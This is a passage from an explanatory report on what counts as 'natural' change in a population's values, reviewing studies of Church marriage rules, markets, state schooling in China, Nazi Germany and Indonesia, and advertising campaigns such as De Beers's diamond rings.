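Schulz and colleagues tried to remove such influences statistically. Their results held when they compared people with similar religious beliefs, and when they controlled for medieval universities and monasteries. Among migrants' children whose ancestral countries had spent less than 120 years under the marriage rules, kinship intensity predicted psychology about as strongly as in the full sample, though less precisely. That supports the link between families and psychology without relying on the Church.

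The evidence that the Church's effect passed through the family is weaker. The researchers estimated that a substantial part of the effect did so among migrants' children, but their estimates for countries and European regions were too imprecise to settle the question.

### Which came first

The Church may have spread earliest to places that were already richer or less clannish. This objection can't be tested directly because there are no surveys of Europeans' trust from the year 500. Schulz and colleagues controlled for population density in 500 and for Roman roads, and ran 40 versions of the regional analysis. All 40 estimates had the predicted sign and 34 were statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that there is no "decisive natural experiment" here and that the Church may have expanded selectively.

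In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), the Harvard economist Benjamin Enke looked for a cause of family structure that couldn't itself depend on people's morals. He found that kinship varied partly with how well the land suited malaria and the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness. People may have stayed close to their relatives where travel carried a high risk of infection. But disease could also affect morals directly, for instance by making people more concerned with purity and more wary of outsiders.

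In Enke's data, societies with tight kinship relied on group loyalty, shame, revenge and ideas of purity, while those with loose kinship relied on general moral principles, guilt and a willingness to punish people who had wronged someone else. Enke allows that morals may also affect kinship. People who already care about strangers may find it easier to leave a clan, and leaving may then make them care more.

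In Enke's mathematical model, parents choose how much effort to spend teaching their children to treat strangers fairly. Parents in a loose-kinship society have more reason to teach this, because their children will need to cooperate with people outside the family. No one in the model plans the society's values, which result from parents' separate decisions about their own children.

### Fairness and food from the market

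Markets may have had a similar effect to the Church's rules, by bringing people into regular contact with strangers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who also worked on the Church study, had tested this earlier with 13 co-authors. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) describes their experiments with 2,148 people from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and residents of a town in Missouri.

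The participants played up to three games with a day's local wage at stake, without knowing who the other players were. In the Dictator Game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the split. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. The Third-Party Punishment Game adds an observer, who has a separate sum worth half the stake and can spend a fifth of it to punish a low offer. The first player then loses three times the amount the observer spent. If the stake is $100 and the first player offers $10, an observer who punishes ends up with $40 instead of $50, and the first player with $60 instead of $90.

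The researchers measured market involvement by the percentage of a community's calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or caught. This ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Missouri and Accra. They also recorded whether each person belonged to a world religion, by which they meant Christianity or Islam. The table gives offers as a percentage of the stake.

| Game | Lowest and highest average offer in any population | Estimated rise if a community goes from buying no food to buying all of it | Estimated rise if a person belongs to a world religion |
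|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26 and 47 | 17 points | 6 points |
| Ultimatum | 25 and 51 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Third-party punishment | 20 and 43 | 11 points | less than 1 point |

Market involvement accounted for 52% of the variation between populations' average offers in the Dictator Game, but all the factors the researchers measured together explained only about a tenth of the variation between individuals' offers. Two populations in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga, made fairly generous offers although they bought little food. When the researchers controlled for differences between continents, the market effect remained but the effect of religion disappeared, because the few participants without a world religion lived in only a few places.

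Henrich and his co-authors take these results as evidence against the view that fairness to strangers comes directly from instincts that evolved in small groups. If it did, fairness shouldn't depend so much on where people get their food. They caution against drawing conclusions about human nature from experiments in industrial countries, because the fairness seen there may be an effect of markets.

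The direction of cause is even less clear here than with the Church. Trade between strangers is easier where people already treat strangers fairly, so fairness may have helped markets to spread. The researchers themselves theorise that markets and norms developed together. A game in which an outsider hands out cash may also remind people of buying and selling, so those who trade often may simply recognise which rules apply. In fact, the researchers chose cash and anonymity to elicit the norms people use with strangers.

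### Trade in folktales and in experiments

Fifteen populations is a very small sample. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) instead used the folktales of 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured market exposure as the share of 30 trade-related ideas, such as "money" and "profit", that occur in a society's stories. He measured what he calls moral universalism by how often words such as "justice" and "fairness" occur compared with words such as "family" and "obedience". A society one standard deviation higher on market exposure was 0.40 higher on universalism and 0.41 higher on trust.

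Enke treated societies with related languages as one cluster, which is one answer to Galton's problem. He also compared societies less than 100 kilometres apart and still found a strong relationship. General modernisation doesn't seem to explain the relationship, because societies whose stories mentioned education more often were less universalist. But counting words ignores how a story portrays its subject, so a tale in which a merchant cheats a village adds to the score for markets, and a tale about a corrupt judge can add to the score for justice.

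To find out whether markets change morals, Enke used two causes of trade that local morals probably didn't affect. One was distance from historical trade routes. The other was the variety of nearby environments, since people with different produce have more reason to trade. He considers the results tentative evidence that markets cause part of the relationship between markets and morals, and he doesn't deny that morals also affect markets. But preachers, soldiers and storytellers also travelled along trade routes, so the routes' effect on folktales need not come from buying and selling.

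Comparing people within one village avoids many of these problems. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) quotes the summary of a study of 543 people in 13 Greenland villages, where some residents take part in markets and others hardly do. Market participants behaved more morally towards anonymous people and applied the same standards to everyone, while non-participants behaved more morally towards fellow villagers. Childhood background and income didn't explain the difference. Nothing in the summary indicates that villagers were assigned to the market, so people who were already comfortable with strangers may have chosen it.

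In a 2009 experiment reported in *Markets and morality* (2024), Chen and Reinhart hired 180 online workers to copy text. They randomly assigned half to be paid for their own accuracy and half according to how they did in a contest. Each worker then answered one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, the only way to save them is to push a man to his death. Of those paid individually, 47% said they would push him, compared with 13% of those in the contest. In the other version, the trolley can be diverted onto a track where it would kill one person, and 83% of each group said they would divert it.

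Random assignment rules out that people's morals determined their pay scheme. However, the experiment lasted about half an hour, and both groups were doing paid work, so it compares two kinds of market. Contests also made workers in poorer countries less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, and workers in richer countries more willing, though splitting 180 people by country leaves small groups. If this reversal is real, the moral effect of markets depends on the country.

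### A result that nobody aimed at

Together, these studies make it likely that family structure and trade affect how people treat strangers. The evidence that medieval bishops' marriage rules led to modern trust is weaker, mainly because of the problems with neighbouring regions and the odd result for the Eastern Church.

On this account, the change was unplanned in the sense relevant to this reading of the question. Early Church councils saw marriage between relatives as an offence against God, merchants wanted to make money, and parents wanted their own children to do well. None of them set out to raise trust in strangers. Even so, the change came from institutions that had their own interests and power over the people affected. The Church gained a say in every marriage, and if people without heirs left it their land, it gained property too. Traders benefit when customers treat strangers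 fairly, whether or not the traders think about it. On the wide definition of influence, the whole change counts, and much of it came from organisations that could punish people who refused to comply.

Without the Church, Europeans' values would still have been shaped by clans and elders, who also rewarded some attitudes and discouraged others. Other religions influenced families differently. Zoroastrians in Persia praised marriage between close relatives, and inheritance customs under Islam encouraged a man to marry his father's brother's daughter. Tight kinship also has advantages. The economist Jonathan Beauchamp, who co-wrote the Church study, says in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that close families come with a financial safety net. In some places, the tsetse fly may be the closest thing to a cause with no institution behind it. *Cultural Evolution* (Galor,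 Klemp and Wainstock, 2026) points to migrations and economic upheavals that left people with customs unsuited to their new circumstances. People didn't plan those effects on culture either, but the causes still came from outside.

On this reading, whether a change counts as natural also depends on what lawmakers knew. Suppose a government today reads the Church study and bans cousin marriage because it wants citizens to trust strangers more. If trust rises, the rise is not natural, because the government planned it. If the same ban had passed a century earlier for religious reasons, the same rise would be natural, although citizens would have gone through the same thing.

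Asking people whether they approve of the result doesn't settle the matter either. Chen and Reinhart discuss an argument, which they trace to Adam Smith, that justifying markets by how well they satisfy preferences is circular if markets helped form those preferences. Similarly, modern Europeans who are glad their ancestors left their clans are judging the change by the values it gave them.

Suppose the polling institute's ten-point rise has a similar cause. A company releases an AI assistant to gain subscribers. People begin to take their problems to it instead of to their parents and cousins, and family ties loosen. Ten years later, agreement with the item has risen from 50% to 60%, though nobody at the company ever thought about the item. If natural change means change that nobody planned, all ten points are natural, and the institute would record that the assistant had no effect on the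 public's values.

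## Schools and churches as deliberate teachers of values

The Church's marriage rules may have changed values without anyone planning it, but the Church also taught other values deliberately, and governments later did the same in schools. If a change in values is natural only when nobody planned it, the changes this teaching produced aren't natural. Anyone who wants a natural baseline therefore has to find out how much of a population's present values came from the teaching.

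### From the catechism to the national school

A catechism sets out a church's teaching, often as questions and answers that children learn by heart. Martin Luther published his Small Catechism in 1529, and the Catholic Church issued one for parish priests in 1566. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan explains in American Political Science Review's *Conversations with Authors* that families and the Church ran education for most of history, with little involvement from central governments.

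In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the historian Eugen Weber described how the French state set out to create a national culture. An official survey of 1863 classed about a quarter of France's communes as places where people didn't speak French. Over the next 50 years, state schools taught village children to speak French and to think of France as their country, and teachers often punished them for using the local language. Weber also credits roads, railways and military service, which reached the villages in the same decades. His account doesn't make clear how much of the national culture came from the schools.

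In *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan (2022) argues that civil wars and other mass violence frightened national elites, who came to doubt that repression or concessions alone would keep order and turned to schools that would teach obedience. Voters' demands can't fully explain why rulers paid for mass schooling, because most children in western Europe and Latin America were already in primary school before democracy arrived. She tests her argument by looking at how primary schooling in the two regions changed after internal conflicts, and she examines Chile after its civil war of 1859 in more detail.

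Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey* (2024) adds evidence about what rulers wanted. According to passages quoted in Econlib's *Obedience School*, a Prussian king worried that peasants who learned too much would leave for the cities. His advisers proposed separate compulsory curricula, so that what children learned in rural schools would be useless for getting a job in a city. A government interested mainly in skills would hardly have done that. In UC San Diego's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent*, Paglayan says politicians also expected children to absorb good behaviour from daily routines such as sitting still, following schedules and marching in silence between rooms.

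The United States fits this explanation less well. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men there could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools began. The country never adopted a national curriculum, and its civil war didn't lead to the kind of state school-building that followed conflicts elsewhere. American schools still taught values. Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, a review of the book, describes them as often Protestant in practice and openly hostile to Catholics. Catholics responded by building their own schools, which enrolled more than 12% of American schoolchildren at their peak in the mid-1960s.

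All this is evidence of what rulers intended. A government can build schools to teach obedience and fail, so measuring the effect requires comparing people who received the teaching with similar people who didn't.

### China's new politics textbooks

China's government provided an unusually good opportunity for such a comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, it introduced new high-school textbooks in every province except Shanghai, with the starting year varying by province. The head of the committee that rewrote the politics textbooks said they would "influence an entire generation of young people". Officials wanted students to trust the government more, to see China's institutions as a form of democracy and to be warier of free markets.

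Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013. Because new textbooks went only to students starting high school, students one year apart in the same province could have studied different books. Suppose that trust in officials is four points higher among students who started in 2008 with the new books than among those who started in 2007. In another province, where both groups used the old books, it is one point higher. The researchers would assume that the one-point difference would have occurred anyway and attribute the other three points to the textbooks.

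Students who used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and rated China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. These changes were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the Church study, a change of this size would move agreement with a survey item from 50% to between 54% and 58%.

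The students may have learned which answers were acceptable. To guard against this, Cantoni and colleagues asked questions unlike those in exams. The answers varied widely, with more students giving the police two out of five for trust than five. The new textbooks also had no effect on trust in banks, charities, foreign investors or people in general, so they hadn't just made students more agreeable. Some students may still have hidden their views.

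Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who had not taken part, and the estimated effects were in the same direction for eight of the 12 groups of questions. Peking University students may have absorbed their textbooks better than other Chinese students, or resisted them more, because the university has a reputation for liberal views.

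Some of the teaching failed. The new textbooks urged students to protect the environment, but students' attitudes moved slightly the other way, perhaps because they thought protection would slow economic growth. Their sense of national identity hardly changed. The textbooks also taught facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new ones were more likely to know that villages elect their heads. Part of the rise in the number who saw China as democratic may therefore have come from learning something true, and not everyone would want to subtract that kind of change when estimating a natural baseline.

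### From one class to a whole population

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a *persuasion rate*. Among people who would not have held a view without the teaching, this is the share who held it because of the teaching. The median across all their questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the questions. They cite earlier estimates of 3% to 8% for the American television channel Fox News.

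On the survey item, a persuasion rate of 8% would persuade four of the 50 people in every 100 who disagree, raising agreement by four points. A rate of 20% would account for all ten points, but only among people who had been through the new lessons. If adults fall into about sixty one-year age groups, ten years of teaching would reach only ten of them, and a persuasion rate of 8% would raise agreement among all adults by less than one point.

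Schools therefore seem a weak explanation for a rise in a single decade, but their effect grows as older people die and younger ones replace them (*cohort replacement*). After 60 years of the same lessons, every adult would have had them, and the population would show the full four-point effect. If the polling institute ran its first survey then, its 50% result would already include those four points.

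This arithmetic assumes that people keep what they learned at school. The Chinese students had left high school one to four years before the survey, which is too recent to test that assumption.

### Germans who were children under the Nazis

The Nazis taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum and in the Hitler Youth, which children had to join. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) measured the effects of this teaching more than half a century after it ended. They used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 and kept only respondents whose parents and grandparents were German, about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted someone as a "committed" antisemite if they chose six or seven on a seven-point scale for each of three hostile statements, such as the claim that Jews have too much influence in the world.

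Among people born in decades other than the 1930s, 3.6% were committed antisemites. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be, after adjusting for sex, education and some other characteristics. They made up about 17% of respondents, so this difference added about one percentage point to the national share, which was between 4% and 5%. By this estimate, a regime that had fallen in 1945 was still responsible for about one in five of the country's committed antisemites.

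Comparing birth decades is weaker evidence than comparing provinces with different textbooks, because Germans born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and post-war hunger, and those born in 1939 were only six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth reply that small children already show prejudice against other groups, and they cite memoirs of Nazi teaching at the age of five or six. They also found that the extra antisemitism in this generation was greatest in districts where openly antisemitic parties had won the most votes between 1890 and 1912, which hardship doesn't easily explain.

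The study credits schools and youth groups because the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town didn't predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s generation was than other generations. This inference is reasonable but not directly tested, because schooling was the same everywhere and the study couldn't compare towns with more and less of it.

People born in the 1920s were also more antisemitic on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, a military force with very high casualties, and died. If they are right, the surveys understate how well the teaching worked.

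### Indonesia's schools and the schools that answered them

The Chinese and German governments controlled nearly all schooling, but Indonesia's did not. In the 1970s, President Suharto's government used oil money to build more than 61,000 primary schools. Besides reading and arithmetic, it wanted them to teach the national language and Pancasila, the official state ideology, which is not tied to Islam. It built the most schools where the fewest children attended state schools, and Islamic schools were especially common in those places.

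Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2025), in *Religion, Education, and the State*, studied what happened next, using records of about 380,000 schools with their founding dates. They compared districts that received many new state schools with districts that received few, and villages before and after a state school opened. For six years after a state school opened, Islamic primary schools opened in the same village at about twice the usual rate. Muslim communities paid for them from religious endowments and donations, which had grown because the price of rice was high. Some preachers called the state schools "school in hell", a pun on their official initials.

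State schools drew pupils away from Islamic primary schools, but more children finished primary school and wanted to continue. When oil prices fell in the early 1980s, the government could not build enough secondary schools for them, so many went to Islamic schools. Each additional state school per 1,000 children reduced the chance of finishing education at an Islamic primary school by about 7%, but raised the chance of attending some Islamic school by about 5%.

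The effect on values was close to the opposite of what the government wanted. Adults who had been young enough to benefit from the new schools did not support Pancasila more than slightly older people did. They were more likely to read Arabic, and in a 2008 survey they prayed, fasted and gave alms more. An index of these practices was 19% higher for each additional school per 1,000 children. The schools helped more people learn the national language, but Muslims who had grown up with the programme were less likely to speak it at home. In the 1977 election, the ruling party's vote share was 2.5 percentage points lower for each additional school per 1,000 children.

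The electoral result is the least certain. The ruling party had contested only one election before school construction began, so Bazzi and colleagues couldn't check whether its support was already falling in those districts. The elections were also not fully free. The results on schools rest on firmer data, and village censuses from the 1980s and 1990s confirm them. Even so, researchers have found that education weakened religious practice in Germany and Turkey, so state school building doesn't always make people more devout.

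### Why some children resisted

Teaching against a minority's culture can also strengthen it where the minority has no school system of its own. After the First World War, several American states banned the German language from their elementary schools to make German-Americans more American. In *Backlash*, Vasiliki Fouka (2020) found that German-Americans who had been children under the bans were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their children distinctly German names.

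Families can strengthen or weaken what a school teaches, depending on whether they agree with it. Voigtländer and Voth report in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012) that parents pass antisemitic attitudes on to their children. In 2015 they quoted a former member of the Hitler Youth, who wrote that children had no chance unless their parents resisted, and that few parents did. In Indonesia, the shift of pupils towards Islamic schools was largest in districts that had voted for Islamic parties in the 1950s. After a 1982 uniform rule effectively banned the veil in state schools, girls moved towards Islamic schools more than boys did.

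In China, by contrast, the children of Communist Party members held different attitudes from other children, but the new textbooks affected both groups about equally. The textbooks also replaced one official account of politics with another, whereas the American bans and the Indonesian programme challenged a language or religion that people practised at home. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a campaign works best when it builds on what children already hear from their families.

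### Subtracting the campaigns

All these studies estimate how much a campaign changed people's values. Subtracting every such change and calling what remains the population's natural values raises several problems, the first of which concerns the people used for comparison.

| Country | People whose values the researchers studied | People they compared them with | What the comparison group had been through |
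|---|---|---|---|
| China | Students with the new politics textbooks | Students with the old ones | An earlier politics course, also written for the state |
| Germany | People born in the 1930s | People born earlier or later | Schools of the Empire, the Weimar Republic, the occupation or the two post-war states |
| Indonesia | Children in districts with many new state schools | Older children, and children in districts with fewer | Islamic schools and older state schools |

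In China, the estimate of four to eight points on the survey item measures the difference between two official curricula, so it is useful for judging what the new textbooks added. It doesn't measure the opinions of students who had never had politics lessons, because the survey included no such students. People who never went to school would not be an untaught comparison group either, since parents and priests taught them.

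Influences can also combine so that their effects cannot be separated. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that people born in the 1930s in a district where antisemitic parties had won 20% of the vote before the First World War would be about 13 points more likely to be committed antisemites than people of other ages in a district where those parties had won no votes. Being born in the 1930s accounts for about four of those points, living in the district for about one, and the combination of the two for the other eight. Those eight would disappear if either the Nazi schooling or the older prejudice were removed. An analyst who removes the schooling first will therefore attribute 12 points to it, while one who removes the older prejudice first will attribute only four to the schooling. Campaigners had also promoted the older prejudice, founding parties and collecting 265,000 signatures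 for a petition against Jewish rights in 1881.

A campaign can also affect people it never addressed. In towns where the Nazi generation was especially antisemitic, people born after 1945 were too, even those born after 1975. This held after Voigtländer and Voth controlled for how the towns had voted before 1914. An analyst who corrected only the answers of Germans born in the 1930s would leave the effect on later generations in place.

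Without the Indonesian programme, both the country's religious schools and its secular ones would have been different, and nobody knows what they would have taught. Many Islamic schools opened because the state schools did, and many of their pupils came from state primary schools. Other pupils might never have needed Islamic schools if oil prices had stayed high and the government had built its own secondary schools.

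The polling institute faces the same problem before it has measured any change. Some of the adults in its first survey learned a catechism, most learned a ministry-approved national history, and their parents learned earlier versions of both. If a ministry introduces a new textbook during the following decade, the institute may be able to estimate how many of the ten points it added, provided that some regions adopt it later than others. But the institute cannot work out where the item would have stood if no church or government had ever tried to teach values. The 50% it would use as a starting point already includes the effects of that teaching.

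## Engagement rings and cigarettes: norms made by advertisers

Unlike churches and ministries, which teach values because they want people to hold them, advertisers sometimes change what people think is proper in order to sell more. The standard examples are two American campaigns, one said to have made diamond engagement rings a requirement and the other to have made it respectable for women to smoke in the street. If both stories are true, a few advertisers can create a norm within a generation, but most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the campaigns.

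### The campaign for diamond rings

De Beers, founded in South Africa in 1888, controlled most of the world's diamonds when their price fell during the Depression. *How Diamonds Became Forever* (Sullivan, 2013) reports that in 1938 a De Beers representative wrote to the advertising agency N. W. Ayer to ask whether "the use of propaganda in various forms" might raise sales in the United States.

Epstein (1982), in *Have You Ever Tried to Sell a Diamond?*, quotes the agency's internal papers. Ayer planned to give diamonds to film stars, supply newspapers with stories about the size of celebrities' rings, and have fashion designers talk on the radio about a "trend towards diamonds" that Ayer itself was about to start. It also planned to ask film writers for scenes in which a man buys an engagement ring, according to a memo in American RadioWorks' *With This Ring*. After the war, it arranged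 lectures on engagement rings for girls in high-school assemblies. In its strategy paper for 1947, Ayer aimed to make the ring "a psychological necessity", and in the same year "A diamond is forever" became De Beers's official slogan.

Ayer told De Beers that its campaign was working. It reported that American diamond sales rose 55% between 1938 and 1941. It later reported that by the late 1950s "virtually everyone" in the new generation thought an engagement required a diamond ring. Wholesale diamond sales in the United States grew from $23 million in 1939 to more than $2.1 billion in 1979.

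Ayer had every reason to credit itself when reporting to De Beers, and the sales figures need discounting. Consumer prices rose about fivefold between 1939 and 1979, so the ninetyfold growth in sales was closer to seventeenfold in real terms. The figures also cover all diamond jewellery, bought by a larger and much richer population, and they start from a low point after a decade of depression. The story has also been exaggerated in retelling. Brinig (1990), in *Rings and Promises*, is sceptical about the campaign's effect, but still gives the Mae West film *She Done Him Wrong* as an example of Ayer's work in Hollywood, although it came out in 1933, five years before De Beers approached the agency.

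The campaign did not invent the custom either. In 1938, about three-quarters of De Beers's diamonds were already going into American engagement rings, at an average of $80 a stone, and De Beers wanted Americans to buy more expensive ones. The share of brides who had such a ring is uncertain. Farmer, in the trade magazine Campaign Asia, puts it at 10% of first-time brides in 1940. The Saturday Evening Post's *Common Threads* (2024) also gives 10%, but as a share of gemstone rings, not brides, before the First World War. Quartz's *What the diamond industry is really selling* gives about a fifth of brides. The later figures are also uncertain, since Farmer says the share reached 80% by 1990 and Brinig says it did so by 1965. The polling institute, by contrast, knows that its item started at 50%.

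### Suits for a broken promise

Brinig, a legal scholar, explains the rise mainly by a change in the law. Until the 1930s, a woman in almost any American state could sue a man who broke off their engagement. She could recover her expenses and claim compensation for humiliation and for lost chances of marrying someone else. Courts awarded much more if the couple had had sex. Women were expected to remain virgins until they were engaged, but nearly half of engaged couples reportedly slept together, so a woman whose engagement ended might find it much harder to marry. By the 1930s, many people saw these suits as legalised blackmail, and 15 states abolished them between 1935 and 1945.

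Brinig argues that engagement rings replaced lawsuits over broken engagements. If the man broke his promise, the woman could usually keep the ring, so an expensive one gave him a reason to go through with the wedding and gave her some compensation if he didn't. She notes that American diamond imports began to rise in 1935, when seven states abolished the suits, and that the national advertising started four years later. In her statistical analysis, imports depended most on the share of the population living in states that had abolished the suits, and the advertising campaign had no significant effect.

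The timing doesn't fit the legend well, but the analysis is weaker than it looks. Nobody had kept records of ring sales, so Brinig used imports of gem diamonds. Because most diamond cutters moved from Europe to the United States between 1938 and 1940, she counted cut diamonds before 1939 and uncut ones afterwards. Her yes-or-no variable for advertising changes at about the same time, which makes the campaign's effect hard to separate from the change in what she counted. Her estimate is also so imprecise that it is compatible with advertising having reduced imports by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

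Her demand equation leaves out income, so some of the growth she attributes to the law may have come from the recovery after the Depression. Another equation in the same analysis links the campaign to diamond prices about 43% higher. De Beers had hired Ayer to sell more expensive stones, so a successful campaign should have raised prices, but anything else that changed around 1939 could have contributed. A better test would compare states that abolished the suits early with those that did so late, as Cantoni and colleagues compared Chinese provinces, but the industry had no sales records by state.

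The law and the campaign may have worked together. Once courts stopped protecting engaged women, they had more reason to want a costly pledge, and De Beers was advertising one. Pequignot (2019), in *Why a Diamond Means Forever*, drew on Ayer's records and credits the campaign's success to the way Ayer adapted the advertisements to changes in the economy, courtship and marriage. If she is right, nobody can divide the rise neatly between the advertisers and the legislators, who did not intend to affect jewellery sales.

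Japan is better evidence that advertising can create a custom. When a De Beers campaign began there in 1967, just under 5% of engaged women received a diamond ring. By 1972 the figure was 27%, and by 1981 about 60% of brides wore diamonds. American statutes can't explain that rise. But the Japanese government had banned diamond imports until 1959, and incomes were rising quickly. The advertisements also presented the ring as a sign of modern Western life, which many Japanese couples may already have wanted. De Beers could not establish the custom in Brazil, Germany, Austria or Italy, so its money and control of supply were not enough alone.

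### Ten women on Fifth Avenue

Edward Bernays, a publicist who worked for the American Tobacco Company, consulted the psychoanalyst A. A. Brill, who told him that some women regarded cigarettes as symbols of freedom. On Easter Sunday in 1929, ten young women walked along Fifth Avenue in New York smoking what Bernays called "torches of freedom". American Heritage bases its account on his 1965 memoir. According to History Today's *Edward Bernays*, marketing textbooks later claimed that the march caused a national debate and prompted women to smoke in public.

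Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, examined newspaper coverage of the event. She confirms that Bernays staged it, but calls the idea that the press fell for it "a Bernays-driven myth". Newspapers gave the march a good deal of coverage, but it was much less celebratory than he claimed, and she thinks the march probably never had the influence that he and others attributed to it. She found most of the reports in Bernays's own scrapbook, which one would expect to favor flattering coverage.

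Some reporters suspected a publicity stunt or wrote that the smokers had attracted little notice. Others presented the march as a campaign by emancipated women. None named Bernays or American Tobacco, so readers could not tell that a cigarette company was behind the march.

Even enthusiastic coverage wouldn't show that more women began to smoke outdoors. In their invitation to the march, the organisers complained that people accepted women smoking at home and in restaurants, taxis and theatre lobbies, but not on the pavement, so by their own account much of the taboo had already gone. Bernays also benefited from the idea that ten women had broken it in an afternoon, because a publicist needs clients to believe that publicity works.

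### What television advertising adds to sales

Famous campaigns are a poor guide to advertising in general because people rarely talk about the ones that failed. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, avoided this problem by using fixed rules to choose 288 large American brands of packaged goods. For each brand they estimated the *advertising elasticity*, the percentage by which current and future sales rise if the brand advertises 1% more.

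Firms advertise most where and when they expect people to buy, so high sales during a campaign are weak evidence that the advertising caused them. Shapiro and colleagues used the fact that firms buy as much as 80% of their television time well in advance, often in bulk through agencies, so it is partly chance whether a brand's advertisements run in a city this week or next. They compared each store's sales with its usual sales, allowing for the season and for national changes from month to month. They also compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising, and got almost the same results.

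The median elasticity was 0.014, which means that a typical brand would sell about 1% more if it doubled its advertising. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the adjustments, the median would have been 0.030, so more than half of the apparent effect came from sales patterns that the advertisements hadn't caused. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied advertising between households had found an average of 0.05, and summaries of published studies put it above 0.15. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that journals' preference for impressive results inflated the published figures. If manufacturers earn a 30% margin, only about a third of the brands made back what they spent on advertising.

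If a moral opinion responded to advertising as a typical brand's sales do, doubling a campaign in favor of a survey item would raise agreement from 50% to about 50.5%. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because opinions on euthanasia may not respond as soft drink sales do, and experiments on political persuasion are more relevant.

### When everyone advertises at once

These small effects don't settle how far advertising as a whole changes what people find normal. A brand's advertising elasticity measures how its sales respond when it advertises more and its rivals' advertising stays the same. Shapiro and colleagues also estimated what each brand would lose by not advertising, but they held its competitors' advertising constant, so their estimates don't provide a baseline without advertising, which would require every firm to stop.

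Their method also removes changes that happen across the whole country. If decades of deodorant advertisements persuaded Americans that body odour is shameful, sales would rise in every city together, and the adjustment for national changes would remove the rise. This makes sense when measuring one brand's advertising, since national sales rise for many reasons, but it discards the kind of change that would matter to the polling institute. The main model also assumes that an advertisement loses a tenth of its effect each week, which leaves less than half of 1% after a year, so it would miss a norm that takes a generation to form. All the brands were established ones that shoppers already knew, whereas the diamond ring was new to most Japanese couples in 1967.

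Small effects add up if they point the same way, as Morin argued about weak biases in how people pass on ideas. If 100 advertisers each pushed the survey item a tenth of a point towards agreement, they would account for the whole ten-point rise. Toothpaste brands' competing claims to be the best cancel out, but all the brands assume that teeth should be white. Advertisers of every kind suggest that buying something will make life better. This shared message doesn't prove that the total effect of advertising is large, because each advertiser's effect could be zero.

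### Whether it matters where a want comes from

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the view that wants remain as urgent as ever however much people already have. He argued that producers in a rich country create many of the wants their goods satisfy, most directly through advertising, and called this the *dependence effect*. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. It would make sense to help him find those goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and satisfying these passions only made the demons more active, he might ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

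Galbraith wrote that an urgent want "must be original with" the person who has it. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* pairs this claim with the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1961 reply. Hayek accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones were probably only food, shelter and sex. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant, because people also learn to enjoy music and literature, and Galbraith's reasoning would make all human culture unimportant.

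Hayek is right about this. Requiring wants to be original means setting a baseline of no influence, and almost nothing people care about would meet it. A woman who learned from her grandmother to want a diamond ring would fail the test, and so would one who learned it from a magazine.

Galbraith still has a narrower point. When a company creates a want and then satisfies it, the customer's satisfaction doesn't show that the company has made them better off. Suppose a couple would have been happy with a plain band, but they see an advertisement, start to want a diamond and buy one for $80. They have satisfied the want, but they are $80 poorer and no happier than before. Hayek shows that learned wants can be worth having, but not that this one was. If Brinig is right, the couple did get something for their money, because the ring made the promise of marriage more secure. Whether they wasted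 the $80 therefore depends much more on what the ring does for them than on who first suggested it.

### A single seller

Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what people want, because each is only one influence among many and customers choose between competing offers. That is plausible for products like toothpaste, but De Beers controlled most of the supply of diamonds, so it had reason to promote the custom itself. A jeweller who persuaded the public to want diamonds would have helped every other jeweller too, while De Beers profited whichever shop made the sale. Ayer said the De Beers advertisements had no brand name to promote, "simply an idea".

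De Beers could also change which diamonds Americans valued when its stock changed. For years Ayer had encouraged Americans to see a larger stone as a sign of greater love. In the 1960s, De Beers agreed to market Soviet diamonds, nearly all of them tiny, and Ayer began telling the public that quality mattered more than size. According to Epstein, the average diamond sold shrank from one carat in 1939 to 0.28 of a carat in 1976, almost exactly the average size of the Siberian stones. De Beers then found the new taste hard to reverse. By 1978, buyers saw large diamonds as ostentatious, and sellers were discounting them by as much as 20%.

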